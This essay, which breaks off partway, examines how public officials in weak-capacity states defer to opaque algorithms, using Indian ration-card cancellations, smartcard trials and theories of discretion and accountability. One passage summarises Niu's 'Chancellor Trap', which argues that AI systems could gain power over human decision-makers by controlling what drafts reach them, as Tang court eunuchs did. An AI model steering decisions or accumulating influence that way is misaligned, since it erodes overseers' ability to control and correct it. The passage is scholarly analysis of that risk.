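# Accountability and discretion when public officials defer to opaque algorithms in states with weak capacity

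## What discretion, accountability and state capacity mean here

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who receives a welfare grant, which firm a tax office audits and whose name stays on the electoral roll. Here, an algorithm is a computed procedure that turns records about a person or firm into an output an official acts on, which may be a yes or no, a match between two files, a score or a draft letter. Many of the agencies now adopting these tools have poor data, few trained staff and weak oversight. Scholars and officials disagree about what happens when public servants in these agencies defer to outputs they cannot explain. Their arguments depend on three terms that people use loosely: discretion, accountability and state capacity. A single decision about food can illustrate all three.

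### One card, decided twice

In India a ration card entitles a household to free or subsidised grain. Imagine a family in Delhi whose card lists a couple, their three children and the husband's brother. The brother found work at a bank, reports an income of ₹6.5 lakh (650,000 rupees) a year on his tax return and moved out in the spring, but his name is still on the card.

Under the older procedure, an inspector visits the house, sees how the family lives and hears from a neighbour where the brother went. He cannot check the bank salary or the husband's unrecorded earnings from day labour. He can remove only the brother's name from the card, report the whole family as too well off, or leave the file until next year. He can also ask for a bribe. Under the Government of India's *Targeted Public Distribution System (Control) Order, 2015*, the head of the local authority and a "designated authority"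 jointly verify and certify the final list of eligible households, and the local authority adopts it by resolution. Those who certify the list rely on an inspector who has met the family, and they can ask him what he saw.

In July 2026 the Delhi government decided such cases another way. *179,000 ration cards 'ineligible' or 'duplicates' in Delhi; to be cancelled* (Bhatia, 2026) reported an order for headquarters to cancel 179,825 cards, covering 745,107 people, after scrutiny of categories that the food department's dashboard had flagged. Of those cards, 144,075 were to be cancelled because tax records showed at least one family member earning more than ₹6 lakh a year. The imagined family would lose its card for the same reason, for all six members, even though the one high earner has moved out. Bhatia mentions no home visits, but some may have taken place, because PTI's *Delhi govt cancelled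 4.20 lakh ration cards in last 10 years* (2026) reported that the department had begun field verification in 2025.

Officials at headquarters know the brother's salary to the rupee, which the inspector could never have known, but they do not know that he moved out. The choices were made earlier, when somebody set the income limit at ₹6 lakh, well above the ₹2.5 lakh limit that the government set for new cards the same month. Somebody also decided that one member's income should count against everyone on the card, and that a card should lapse if the family had drawn no grain for more than twelve months. The department then issued one order for all the cards.

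The case for the inspector is not clear-cut. Delhi's quota is full, as PTI reported, and the department issues new cards only when old ones fall vacant, so each card that a prosperous family keeps is unavailable to a poorer one. Both procedures produce wrongful exclusion, which means refusing or removing someone who is entitled to a card, and wrongful inclusion, which means keeping someone who is not.

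### Discretion

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a particular case. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who rightly counted inaction among those courses, since an inspector who leaves a file untouched has made a decision. Taking a bribe falls outside the definition because it is unlawful, although an official's discretion is the reason people find bribes worth paying.

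The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of who has this discretion. His *Street Level Bureaucracy* examines schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies, whose workers, known as street-level officials, deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that the routines and shortcuts they invent to cope with uncertainty and pressure of work in effect become public policy. For example, if a law grants grain to poor households, whether a household gets it depends on how an inspector with two hundred files interprets "poor".

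In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) compare three stages in how computers change who does the reading, roughly as follows.

| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports staff by storing data | Leads, by assessing cases | Decides, and controls the process |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None |
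| Staff on whom the agency rests | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves | Ample | Little | None for those who carry it out |

Their main example is the Dutch student grant. Officials once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper books, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded he could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officer could accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided; a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the agency moved towards having students enter their own data, and linked its system to the tax authority's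 income records.

In Bovens and Zouridis's account, designers still had discretion because they had to decide what a vague term in the law meant before they could program it. The designers of the student grant system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, but an administrative court rejected it. Such choices by those who design, configure or buy a system, including the choice of ₹6 lakh in Delhi, are system-level discretion, and they bind every case the system handles.

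The scheme has limits that matter outside the Netherlands. Its two authors confined it to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and thought it worked best where the law has an if-then form. The Dutch agency also took about thirty years to move through the stages, whereas Indian food departments often run them all at once. In Hindustan Times' *Over 7.5 million names removed from free ration list in Maharashtra*, officials say the central government used data from eight departments to flag 17.8 million people in that state as potentially ineligible, and left the deletions to the state. Maharashtra refused to act on flags based on landholding, because land is not a criterion for its cards. It then sent staff to the homes of the remaining 9.4 million. This one procedure combined system-level discretion in the capital, a refusal by the state government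 and street-level visits.

### Accountability

Goldsmith and Yang note that discretion and accountability often conflict, because the more officials tailor decisions to the case, the harder it is for an auditor to hold them to a uniform standard. Automation is appealing partly because it might ease this conflict. Whether it does depends on what accountability means, and people often use the word to mean little more than good behaviour.

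In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor first has to inform the forum about its conduct, often giving reasons when something has gone wrong. The forum can then question the actor, who must explain and justify that conduct. The forum then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a minister's resignation or bad publicity. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing out information. He also doesn't count transparency as accountability, because open information may not be scrutinised by any particular forum. For example, an agency can publish its source code even if nobody has the standing to ask about it.

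In the case of the cancelled card, the department informs the family if it tells them it cancelled the card because of the brother's salary. To explain the decision, someone must be able to say why the salary of a man who has moved out should count, and the dealer at the ration shop cannot. The consequences might be a restored card, a reprimand or a court order that changes the rule for everyone. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

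Forums therefore need their own means of holding officials to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" as part of accountability.

### State capacity

State capacity is an agency's ability to carry out its tasks, given its data, staff, money and oversight. It is a property of individual agencies and the bodies that oversee them, and it varies a great deal within one country. India's Supreme Court supervised food distribution for years in litigation that began in 2001, and South Africa's Constitutional Court enforces a constitutional right to social security, yet welfare offices under both courts struggle to answer their mail.

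Das (2022), in *Algorithms in Government*, treats developing countries as a class, with an "extreme legitimacy, accountability, and transparency problem", poor local data and little leverage over the technology companies they depend on. This is a useful list of dangers, but it is too coarse to describe any particular office. In one of Das's own cases, Serbia's health ministry had people who could check a vendor's claim about accuracy. Radiologists in a Belgrade pilot checked more than 200 chest X-rays that algorithms had read, and found that one algorithm was accurate 71.4% of the time, less than its vendor had claimed.

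Four shortages bear most on what happens when officials defer.

**Data.** The 2015 ration order, as published on Indian Kanoon, bars any increase in the number of people covered in each state until the next census figures are available. India last completed a census in 2011. Tax records contain nothing about a day labourer's earnings.

**Staff.** Officials in the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand checked more than 2.3 million ration-card holders between 28 April and 29 June 2026 (Soni 2026, *Over 18,000 Bogus Ration Cards Uncovered*). That is more than 36,000 a day. The food commissioner told Soni that further checks would wait because the government was busy with other work, including revising the electoral roll.

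An audit requires somebody to draw a sample of decisions and count the mistakes, as the radiologists did. Das found that nobody had yet comprehensively assessed most of the initiatives he surveyed.

When officials remove a family from the ration list by mistake, redress requires someone with the power to restore its card before the grain runs out. If the quota is full and the family can only reapply, it may have to wait behind people who were never on the list.

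An agency can lack one kind of capacity and have plenty of another. Delhi's food department has better income data on salaried people than any inspector ever had, but it may still be slow to correct errors.

### Tools, opacity and deference

"Algorithm" covers tools that go wrong in different ways. A fixed eligibility check compares a recorded fact with a threshold, such as income above ₹6 lakh or no grain drawn for twelve months. Anyone who has the rule and the record can redo the check by hand. If the result is wrong, the error is in the record or the rule.

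Record matching links entries in different databases that are thought to concern the same person or household. Delhi's order also removed 20,391 people whom the department found registered in another state, and 4,987 whose entry in Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, listed them as dead. Matching is easy when both databases hold the same correct identity number. Otherwise, the software compares names, ages and addresses, and somebody has to decide how similar two entries must be to count as a match. People can then lose a benefit because they share a name with someone else or because their own name is spelled differently in two databases. Telangana's ration system and the revision of West Bengal's electoral roll both rely on matching. Delhi's income check does too, since officials must link a tax return to a name on a card before they can apply any income limit.

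A statistical score ranks cases by how likely they are to involve something such as fraud or tax evasion, based on patterns in past cases. Das mentions an Argentine model, built on data about 200,000 people in vulnerable areas, that predicted school dropout and teenage pregnancy. Auditors can judge such a score only over many cases, because no single record can show whether it was right for one person. Language models, the newest of these tools, generate text, which can be false even when it reads well. An official can ask one to summarise a file or draft a refusal, and Goldsmith and Yang stress that staff without technical training can question it and refine its answers.

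Labels are a poor guide to what kind of tool is being used. Kerala began checking ration cards against income-tax data in September 2026, and the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), reporting on the reclassification of the cards, described the exercise as using AI. Finding out whether anyone on a card pays income tax appears to require only record matching and a fixed rule.

An algorithm is opaque when the people who use it or are subject to it cannot tell why it produced a result. One cause is secrecy, when a vendor guards its code or an agency fears that people will game the rule. Disclosure solves that problem. It does little when the cause is complexity, because a reader cannot follow a model with thousands of interacting terms even with every term on paper. Testing the model on known cases helps more. The third cause is lack of skill, when the logic is simple and open but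 no one in the office or the family can follow it. This may be the most common cause in a weak agency, and it makes even a fixed check opaque. The Delhi family needs only someone to tell it which name and which figure made it lose the card.

Deference means following an algorithm's output without independently judging the case. An official who visits the house, finds the flag correct and cancels the card has not deferred. Sometimes a rule requires deference, as when the Dutch law of 1986 left clerks with only typing to do. Sometimes workload or software forces it, because an official who is allowed to disagree in principle has 36,000 cards to get through or a screen with no field for objections. Officials also sometimes defer out of habit. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, even against other evidence, automation bias.

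The causes of deference matter because they need different remedies. Training may help officials who defer out of habit, but it will do nothing for those whom the law forbids to depart from the output. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. When Hindustan Times reported, Maharashtra had deleted 7.5 million of its 9.4 million flagged names and was still checking the rest. A very accurate list could produce that figure, but so could inspectors who confirmed flagged names without question. In Haryana, according to The Tribune's *7.22 lakh members of 4.03 lakh BPL ration card families under scanner*, officials are examining land, vehicle and income records before they act against suspected families. If the suspicion came from those same records, this examination may only repeat the original check.

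### Three views and where they part

One view is that algorithms should take over much of the discretion of street-level officials, because in agencies that cannot police their own staff, this discretion leads to bribery, favouritism and error. A second is that deferring to algorithms weakens the state, because officials who stop judging cases lose the ability to do so and leave citizens with nobody to argue with. A third is that algorithms are acceptable only under certain conditions, including that people can learn the reason for a decision, that a human has real power to reverse it, and that the agency can test the tool.

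The three disagree on five questions that are entirely or mostly factual. Does the official or the algorithm make better decisions? When an agency automates, does discretion disappear, or does it move to designers, vendors and ministries? Do officials who are supposed to review an algorithm's output catch its errors? Does an agency that defers to an algorithm keep learning about the people it serves? Who can be held accountable when a decision is wrong?

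## The view that algorithms should replace officials' discretion

People who want algorithms to replace inspectors point to what officials do when nobody checks on them. An inspector who alone decides whether a family keeps its ration card can sell the decision, favour a cousin, or fill in the form without leaving home, and his supervisor has no practical way of finding out. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) cites case studies in which as much as 70 to 85 percent of the money meant for the poor never reached them.

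Governments that buy these systems defend them on the same grounds. The south Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines records from up to 30 databases to judge whether families qualify for welfare. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in the state's information technology department, said in Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) that in-person verification had been "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused and led to corruption". He called the new method "transparent and accountable". Samagra Vedika has also wrongly denied food to poor families because of false matches, but these errors don't refute his criticism of in-person verification.

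Supporters argue that a computer applying a rule treats like cases alike, so a family without a cousin in the office gets the same answer as a family with one. They also argue that it leaves a record of every decision, whereas an inspector records only what he chooses to. Even *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithm Accountability* (Cavalcante, 2024), which is mostly about the risks, mentions fewer opportunities for corruption among the possible benefits of AI in public services.

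### Bribery as a calculation

The theory behind this view is older than the software. Robert Klitgaard, an American scholar of development, put it into a formula in his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*:

C = M + D − A

In *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, Klitgaard (1998) described corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability, meaning that it tends to appear where someone has monopoly power over a good or service, can decide who gets it and how much, and does not have to answer for the decision. The ration office meets all three conditions because no other office issues the card, the inspector decides who keeps it, and nobody revisits the house to check the decision.

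Klitgaard called corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". He thought many officials would give in when bribes are large, the chance of getting caught is small and the penalties are light. Suppose a family offers an inspector ₹3,000 to let it keep a card it no longer qualifies for. He thinks he has a 1 in 200 chance of getting caught and losing a job worth ₹400,000 to him. His expected loss is ₹2,000, so he takes the money.

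A government can change this calculation by catching more bribe-takers or punishing them harder, but that takes auditors, investigators and working courts, which a weak state lacks. It can also take the decision away from the inspector. If software cancels every card on which somebody earns more than ₹6 lakh, as in Delhi, the family gains nothing by bribing him. Automation looks most attractive where oversight is worst because this second method doesn't depend on catching anybody.

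A circular ordering inspectors to apply the same income limit would do much less, because an inspector can ignore it as easily as he ignored the law. Klitgaard warned that laws and controls prove insufficient where the systems to implement them don't exist. Software that blocks the card's renewal is harder to ignore. The family might still bribe the clerk who types in its income, so the benefit depends on the data coming from a source the local office doesn't control.

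Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* calls the formula "affirmatively misleading and therefore dangerous". Raghunandan (2019), in *How to Control Over-the-Counter Corruption*, is milder and allows that the formula's remedies may work "in a text-book fashion" for bribes people pay at a counter to get a service. Taken literally as a sum, the formula is wrong. Its terms have no units, and adding them implies that a given cut in discretion reduces corruption by the same amount everywhere. But where auditors are good and courts work, an official with wide discretion may have little opportunity to abuse it.

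The formula also leaves out the good that discretion does, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to automate. The Delhi inspector who strikes the absent brother off the card and leaves the other five people on it is using discretion, but the formula includes discretion only as a source of corruption. Klitgaard was more careful. He wrote that governments must reduce or regulate monopolies, but that official discretion "must be clarified", which falls well short of abolishing it. He also said that fighting corruption can cost more in money, red tape and lost efficiency than it saves.

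According to Cavalcante, federal auditors found that Brazil's social security institute refused many more benefit claims without adequate explanation after it automated their first assessment. The institute had also not replaced the staff it needed to analyse claims, and processing sometimes took four times as long as the law allows.

Nor does an algorithm do anything about the M. The family still has only one office to apply to after the software arrives.

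### Tighter rules for weaker agencies

Klitgaard's formula applies to any organisation, in "Ouagadougou or Washington", so it does not explain why a weak state should automate decisions that a strong one leaves to its staff. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama offered an argument for that difference in *What Is Governance?* (2013). In his terms, an agency has more autonomy when its political masters give it fewer and more general instructions. He argued that the quality of government first rises with autonomy and then falls, in an inverted U. An agency with no autonomy is slow and indecisive because rules constrain its every step. An agency with complete autonomy has escaped political control, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan had when they took over foreign policy before the world wars.

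In Fukuyama's view, the best degree of autonomy for an agency rises with its capacity. If an agency is staffed by well-trained professionals, he would loosen the rules, because such people police themselves to some extent and need room to experiment. If it is staffed by "incompetent, self-dealing political appointees", he would restrict their discretion, because nobody can trust them to judge well or stay honest. This would explain why development agencies tell poor countries to limit their officials' discretion while rich countries try to expand it. Fukuyama quotes Klitgaard's formula in support, although he leaves out the monopoly term.

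He also thought that every government should raise the capacity of its agencies, but that this is hard and slow, and that in the meantime it can adjust the rules to suit the staff it has. To turn this into a case for automation, supporters need to add only that software constrains officials more tightly than any other rule, and that a ministry can install it faster than it can train ten thousand inspectors.

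That last step assumes that someone can write good rules, but a ministry that cannot recruit competent inspectors may not have competent rule-writers either. Programming a computer to follow conflicting instructions also would not reconcile them. Fukuyama gives examples of political masters issuing instructions that no agency could follow, such as telling a state-owned utility to recover its costs, serve all the poor and charge businesses efficient prices.

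The argument also conflates the freedom that ministers leave an agency with the freedom an inspector has with a particular family. These can move in opposite directions. An Indian food department may have rules for everything and inspectors who do as they please, because nobody enforces the rules. Fukuyama noticed that India did not fit his scheme neatly, because it was famous for both corruption and excessive red tape. Asked whether it needed more autonomy or less, he answered "probably both". He thought the agency that auctioned radio spectrum needed much stricter rules after a scandal, while the water authority in Hyderabad needed relief from conflicting political demands. His argument can therefore support automating a decision only in a particular agency, and only after someone has examined that agency.

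Fukuyama's curves are also hypotheses, drawn to illustrate his idea, and the commentary is largely a complaint that nobody had good measures of capacity or autonomy. Even if the curves are right, the one for the weakest agency falls at the end where rules leave officials no discretion. Someone who accepts the whole argument should therefore want officials in a weak agency to have some discretion, though less than in a strong one.

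### The smartcard experiment in Andhra Pradesh

The evidence that technology can discipline officials is mixed, but better than the theory might suggest. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an experiment in which time-stamped photographs, combined with financial incentives, got teachers in charity-run schools to turn up more often. They also cite a similar scheme for nurses, which vested interests subverted after the government took it over from a charity. Their own study is much larger, and the government ran the technology from the start.

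It took place in Andhra Pradesh, which then included Telangana, and concerned two programmes. One guarantees every rural household in India 100 days of paid work a year, mostly manual labour on projects such as small irrigation works. The other pays pensions to elderly, widowed and disabled people, among others. On the work scheme, a local official called a field assistant recorded who had worked. Workers were supposed to collect their wages from a post office, but many, especially those who could not read, gave the field assistant their passbooks and let him withdraw the cash.

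This made theft easy. In the economists' example, a worker has earned ₹100, but the field assistant reports ₹150 and gives the worker ₹90. The assistant keeps ₹60, with ₹50 coming from the taxpayer and only ₹10 from the worker. He could also report work by people who didn't exist, or by real people who had done no work and never heard about the payment.

Under the new system, banks took charge of the money, and their contractors hired local women to pay it out in the villages. Each person who enrolled got a smartcard linked to their fingerprints. To collect a payment, the worker put the card in a hand-held device and pressed a finger to it. If the print matched, the woman paid out the cash and the device printed a receipt.

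The state government let the researchers choose by lottery where the cards would arrive first in eight districts with a rural population of about 19 million. Of the 296 subdistricts in the lottery, 112 got the system early and 45 got it last. The other 139 got it in between, so that the researchers could finish their surveys before the last group switched. In 2012, about two years after the start, they surveyed more than 8,000 households to measure what they call leakage, the gap between what the government said it had paid and what people said they had received.

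By then, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts went to people with smartcards. The researchers compared everyone in those subdistricts with everyone in the late ones, so their results describe the effect of a government's decision to introduce smartcards when the rollout is only half complete.

| | Late subdistricts | Difference in early subdistricts |
|---|---|---|
| Days from finishing work to collecting pay | 34 | 5.8 to 10 fewer |
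| Minutes spent collecting each payment for work | 112 | 22 fewer |
| Weekly household earnings from the work scheme | ₹146 | ₹35 more |
| Leakage from the work scheme | 30.7% | 12.7 points lower |
| Leakage from pensions | about 6% | 2.8 points lower |
| Card-holding households that did scheme work | 42% | about 7 points more |

Workers received more money while the government spent no more, so less of it was going missing, though it is harder to say how much less. Many households held several of the cards that register people for the work scheme, so the researchers had to scale up the official payments. With this adjustment, they estimated leakage at 30.7 percent in the late subdistricts and 18 percent in the early ones. The scaling made the estimate less precise, with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine even if the smartcards had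 no effect. The evidence for the unscaled fall, of about ₹25 per household a week, is somewhat stronger.

Most of the improvement came from real people who had received neither work nor money while officials claimed wages in their names. Once these people had smartcards, a field assistant could no longer collect their wages without their knowledge, and he seems to have responded by giving them actual work. Budget caps probably stopped field assistants from recovering their losses through more false claims. On the work scheme, the system cost about $4 million a year in the study districts and reduced leakage by an estimated $38.5 million.

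This is impressive, but the researchers tested payment and identity technology, not an algorithm that makes decisions. The device only checked whether the person at the counter was the person on the card. Village assemblies still proposed who should receive pensions, and field assistants still recorded how many days people had worked.

In Klitgaard's terms, the smartcards raised accountability and left discretion mostly unchanged, because stealing a labourer's wages, like taking a bribe, was never an exercise of discretion. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a machine can keep money out of officials' hands. It does not test whether a machine should choose between families, which needs a different kind of test, such as the property valuation experiment in Dakar.

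Two further details complicate its use as evidence for weak states. In villages that switched to the new system, payments sped up just as much for people without smartcards, so the faster pay probably came from moving the cash to the village and not from the fingerprints. Leakage fell only among people who had the cards, and neither comparison was part of the lottery. Andhra Pradesh is also not an especially weak state. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* describes it as ahead of many other Indian states in administrative capacity and says the state put a lot of political effort into the project. Even so, the government nearly scrapped the smartcards in 2013 because local officials, whose income was at stake, kept passing on bad stories about them and few good ones.

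### What went differently in Jharkhand

The same three economists later got much worse results when they studied stricter identity checks in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, where reforms tied subsidised grain to Aadhaar. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used randomised and natural experiments and found that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

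The state had also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018, saying they belonged to "ghosts". The Wire reported that the economists surveyed a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88 percent belonged to genuine households. Some of those households may have been too well off to qualify.

Even the fall in corruption is disputed. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that public summaries of the study wrongly gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage. The study's economists defended their interpretation. It matters whether the corruption finding came from a randomised experiment, which assigns people to groups by lottery, or a natural experiment, which compares groups formed by events. The loss of benefits counts against the view under either method.

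The difference most likely arose from how each state treated people whom the machine did not recognise. In Andhra Pradesh, people who had no smartcard, or whose fingerprints would not scan, could still be paid against a paper list. The researchers at first regarded this as a loophole, and it did let some theft continue. About 11 percent of the households on the work scheme's books in the late subdistricts did not exist or had moved away for good, and the smartcards did not measurably change that share. By 2016, however, the researchers thought the loophole had protected legitimate beneficiaries. They recommended something similar for other programmes moving to Aadhaar, but Jharkhand chose stricter checks.

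This comparison is not an experiment. The two states differ in wealth and administration, and handing out grain is a different job from paying wages. Still, the explanation fits what happened, and it is a problem for the view that human judgement should be removed altogether. The randomised result most favourable to machines comes from a system in which a woman in the village could pay a worker whom the machine had failed to identify.

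### Who inspects the rule?

Even if the algorithm works and leaves the inspector no decisions to sell for bribes, somebody still chose the income limit it applies, and that person has interests too. Klitgaard raised the crudest version of this worry in 1998 when he asked what happens if "the people on top are themselves corrupt". He answered that democratic reforms were bringing in leaders who wanted to fight corruption but mostly did not know how. That was optimistic even then, and he conceded that many leaders were ambivalent because they also benefited from the existing system.

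Officials can have a motive to write a harsh rule even if they are not corrupt. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the reporters in Telangana that a fraud-finding system costs money, so a government has to justify the expense by finding enough fraud. This gives it a reason to tolerate more wrongful exclusions. A ministry with a savings target can harm families across the state at once, many more than an inspector with a grudge could harm from his own list.

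Supporters reply that one rule is far easier to inspect than thousands of officials. To check whether a thousand inspectors are honest, an auditor has to revisit a sample of houses for each of them, and an inspector can always claim that he saw something she didn't. She can judge whether an income limit of ₹6 lakh is fair by reading it. A minister who wants to favour his own supporters through the rule has to put the favour in writing, where a court or a newspaper may find it. When a court strikes down a bad rule, the correction reaches everybody at once, including the families who never complained.

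This reply is good where the rule is public, as Delhi's income limit was, but much weaker in Telangana. When the reporters used India's right-to-information law to ask for Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats, the state refused because the company that built the system had "rights over" them. Ranjan said several departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but Pulitzer Center reported that neither the state nor the company had published data that would let anyone verify such claims. To check what he said, an outsider would have had to go from house to house, as an auditor of inspectors does.

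## The view that deference to algorithms weakens the state

An auditor who goes from house to house checking Samagra Vedika's results must be able to tell a poor household from one that is hiding its income, and know which neighbours to believe. The old inspectors should have had the same skill. People who think deference weakens the state fear that after some years of following an algorithm, nobody in the agency will have it. The agency would then be unable to tell whether its algorithm was working, and would have nobody to take over if it failed.

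This complaint would apply even to an algorithm that made fewer mistakes than the inspectors when it was first introduced.

### From checking outputs to losing control

The argument is a chain of five empirical claims. Each could be tested, although the last depends on what one means by governing a tool.

| Step | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Officials stop judging cases and start verifying outputs | Watch them work, and time how long they spend on each case |
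| Managers reward output, so officials who raise doubts suffer for it | Compare the appraisals of officials who often override the tool with those of officials who never do |
| Officials' judgment decays | Have them decide cases without the tool, and repeat this some years later |
| Errors accumulate and the agency doesn't notice | Have outsiders recheck a sample of decisions |
| The agency can no longer govern the tool | Ask its staff to explain a result, find a planted error and get the rule changed |

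Whether the state ends up worse off depends partly on values, because the lost judgment has to be weighed against whatever the algorithm achieved, such as fewer bribes. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still prefer the algorithm. The full sequence is also less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

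An Indian government employee made this argument in 2026 by comparing AI with the Green Revolution. In the mid-1960s India relied on American food aid, which the United States used as leverage to push for modern farming. India adopted high-yield seeds and pesticides and became self-sufficient in food, but it now accounts for nearly a quarter of the groundwater extracted worldwide, more than the United States and China combined. The employee expects AI to have a similar effect on public administration, only faster. Officials will process more files, and those who stop to question an output will look slow beside their colleagues. When families lose benefits by mistake, departments will add checklists and dashboards instead of rebuilding their staff's judgment. The crisis would come later, when governments need people who can audit and override much more advanced AI but have only officials who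 spent years approving AI outputs.

The author argues by analogy and offers no case of an office where this has happened. The analogy also helps the other side, because the author concedes that India could not have made a better decision at the time, and a minister whose ration system is failing now could say the same about software. Much of the damage to groundwater came from free or cheap electricity for pumps, which governments could have charged for without giving up the new seeds. The comparison is strongest on measurement. Harvests appear in every year's statistics, while the water table fell for years before many people paid attention. A department likewise counts the files it closes but does not measure how well its staff can judge a case.

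Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, makes an academic version of the argument using the history of imperial China. The emperors made the final decisions, but they could not read every report, so they depended on people who sorted and drafted documents for them. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers gained the authority to put some reports before the emperor and delay others, and they eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. Niu thinks AI can gain similar power, because approving a polished draft takes much less work than checking the records behind it. If this is right, an agency can lose control even if its officials keep their skills, because an official who could judge the case well will still approve the draft if she has two hundred others waiting.

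Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI sectors. Niu interprets this as a sign that capable governments absorb failures internally, out of public view. But fewer recorded failures may just mean fewer failures, and Niu does not claim to measure how safe the systems are. The result also fits poorly with concerns about weak states, since it suggests that hidden failures are mainly a problem in strong ones.

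Some agencies reach the last step without going through the others, because they never understood their tools. Izdebski, Turashvili and Harutyunyan report in *The Digitalization of Democracy* that when parents in the Polish city of Wrocław asked about errors in a system that allocated nursery places, local officials referred them to the company that had developed it. Poland's state auditors found that people who used the software for assigning judges to cases knew little about how it worked and got much of their training a year and a half after it was introduced. The same essay adds that officials in low- and middle-income countries know even less about such systems. Never having understood a tool may well be the more common way for a weak agency to lose control of it, and "hollowing out" is then a slightly misleading name, because the officials never had the ability that the term implies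 they lost.

### Buying the look of a capable agency

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) asked in *Capability Traps?* how governments can spend decades on reform without getting much better at their work. They identified two techniques of failure that both apply to software, although they had schools, courts and finance ministries in mind.

The first is isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations for adopting the outward form of a capable organisation without acquiring its abilities. Every agency needs to be seen as legitimate, and it can achieve this by delivering results or by pointing out that it does things the way successful countries do. An agency that cannot deliver will find copying easier, and donors encourage copying when they reward modern-looking reforms without checking whether they work.

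A welfare department with a backlog and a reputation for bribery might buy a fraud-scoring system like one used in a richer country. In the richer country, investigators follow up a sample of the flagged cases, and analysts use the findings to correct the score. If the department buys only the software and a dashboard, its minister can announce how many suspicious cases the system has found, but nobody will know how many involved fraud.

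*Building State Capability*, by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, mentions IT systems that governments introduce and then don't use. Copying other states' systems in this way wastes money, but an unused fraud score can't take away anyone's grain. The danger is greater when clerks follow the score without the testing that made it tolerable elsewhere.

Copying a practice without understanding it can still work. Pritchett and colleagues point out that handwashing can prevent infection even if people have no idea why. Similarly, a check for duplicates will find the same correct identity number on two ration cards whether or not the clerk understands databases. A risk score is different because the patterns it relies on can change, and somebody has to notice when they do. The charge of mimicry is therefore much more serious against risk scores than against simple checks.

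### Too much weight too soon

The second technique is premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation tasks before it can perform them. Pritchett and colleagues compare this to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge. The scaffolding may look a lot like a bridge, but it collapses under the truck, and the builders have to start again.

They think of capability as how well an organisation performs under a given stress. An army can perform well on parade and fail in battle. In a public agency, stress comes from the gap between what an official would gain by breaking the rules and what the policy requires of him. A customs officer who collects the same low tariff on everything has few favours to sell. If tariffs are high and goods for certain uses are exempt, importers will pay him to call their goods exempt, and his superiors will struggle to prove he was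 wrong. When stress exceeds what the agency can withstand, the three scholars expect its officials to abandon its purpose and some agencies to reorganise around taking bribes. They conjecture that officials may abandon the agency's purpose suddenly.

An algorithm can reduce this kind of stress. Delhi's income limit resembles the uniform tariff, so a theory that people often use against ambitious reforms is also one argument for automation.

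But the order in Delhi also shifted work from inspectors to the officers who handle appeals, and the department may not have strengthened the appeals office at all. If one in ten of the 179,825 families objected to losing their cards, and 50 officers each properly examined five objections a day, the work would take about 72 working days, so some families would wait more than three months for grain. An officer could go faster by just looking up the same tax record again. He could also take bribes to restore families' cards, since the decision is now his.

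When a reform fails in this way, agencies tend to choose remedies that look sensible but also fail. Pritchett and colleagues list a better policy, more training, more money, and "cocooning", which means running a project through a separate system that works but never spreads. A department with a bad algorithm can buy a newer one, train its clerks, or let the vendor's engineers run a pilot that works only while they are there. Each may help a little, but none will help much if the appeals desk still has 50 officers. In a later article, *Looking Like a State* (2013), the same three scholars add that unrealistic expectations undercut local learning. This describes weak agencies better than the idea that their judgment decays, because an agency that is always catching up with its latest system may never develop the judgment that critics fear it will lose.

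Their figures also show why governments are impatient. They calculated that Haiti would need roughly 14 years to reach the median developing country's level of government effectiveness, even if it improved as fast as the twenty fastest improvers did between 1998 and 2008. They stress that this is rough arithmetic based on subjective ratings, but a minister who needs to distribute grain next month cannot wait years.

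### What officials' judgment is worth

The argument also depends on officials in weak agencies having judgment worth keeping. Three field studies suggest that they often do, though people who have dealt with a corrupt inspector may doubt it.

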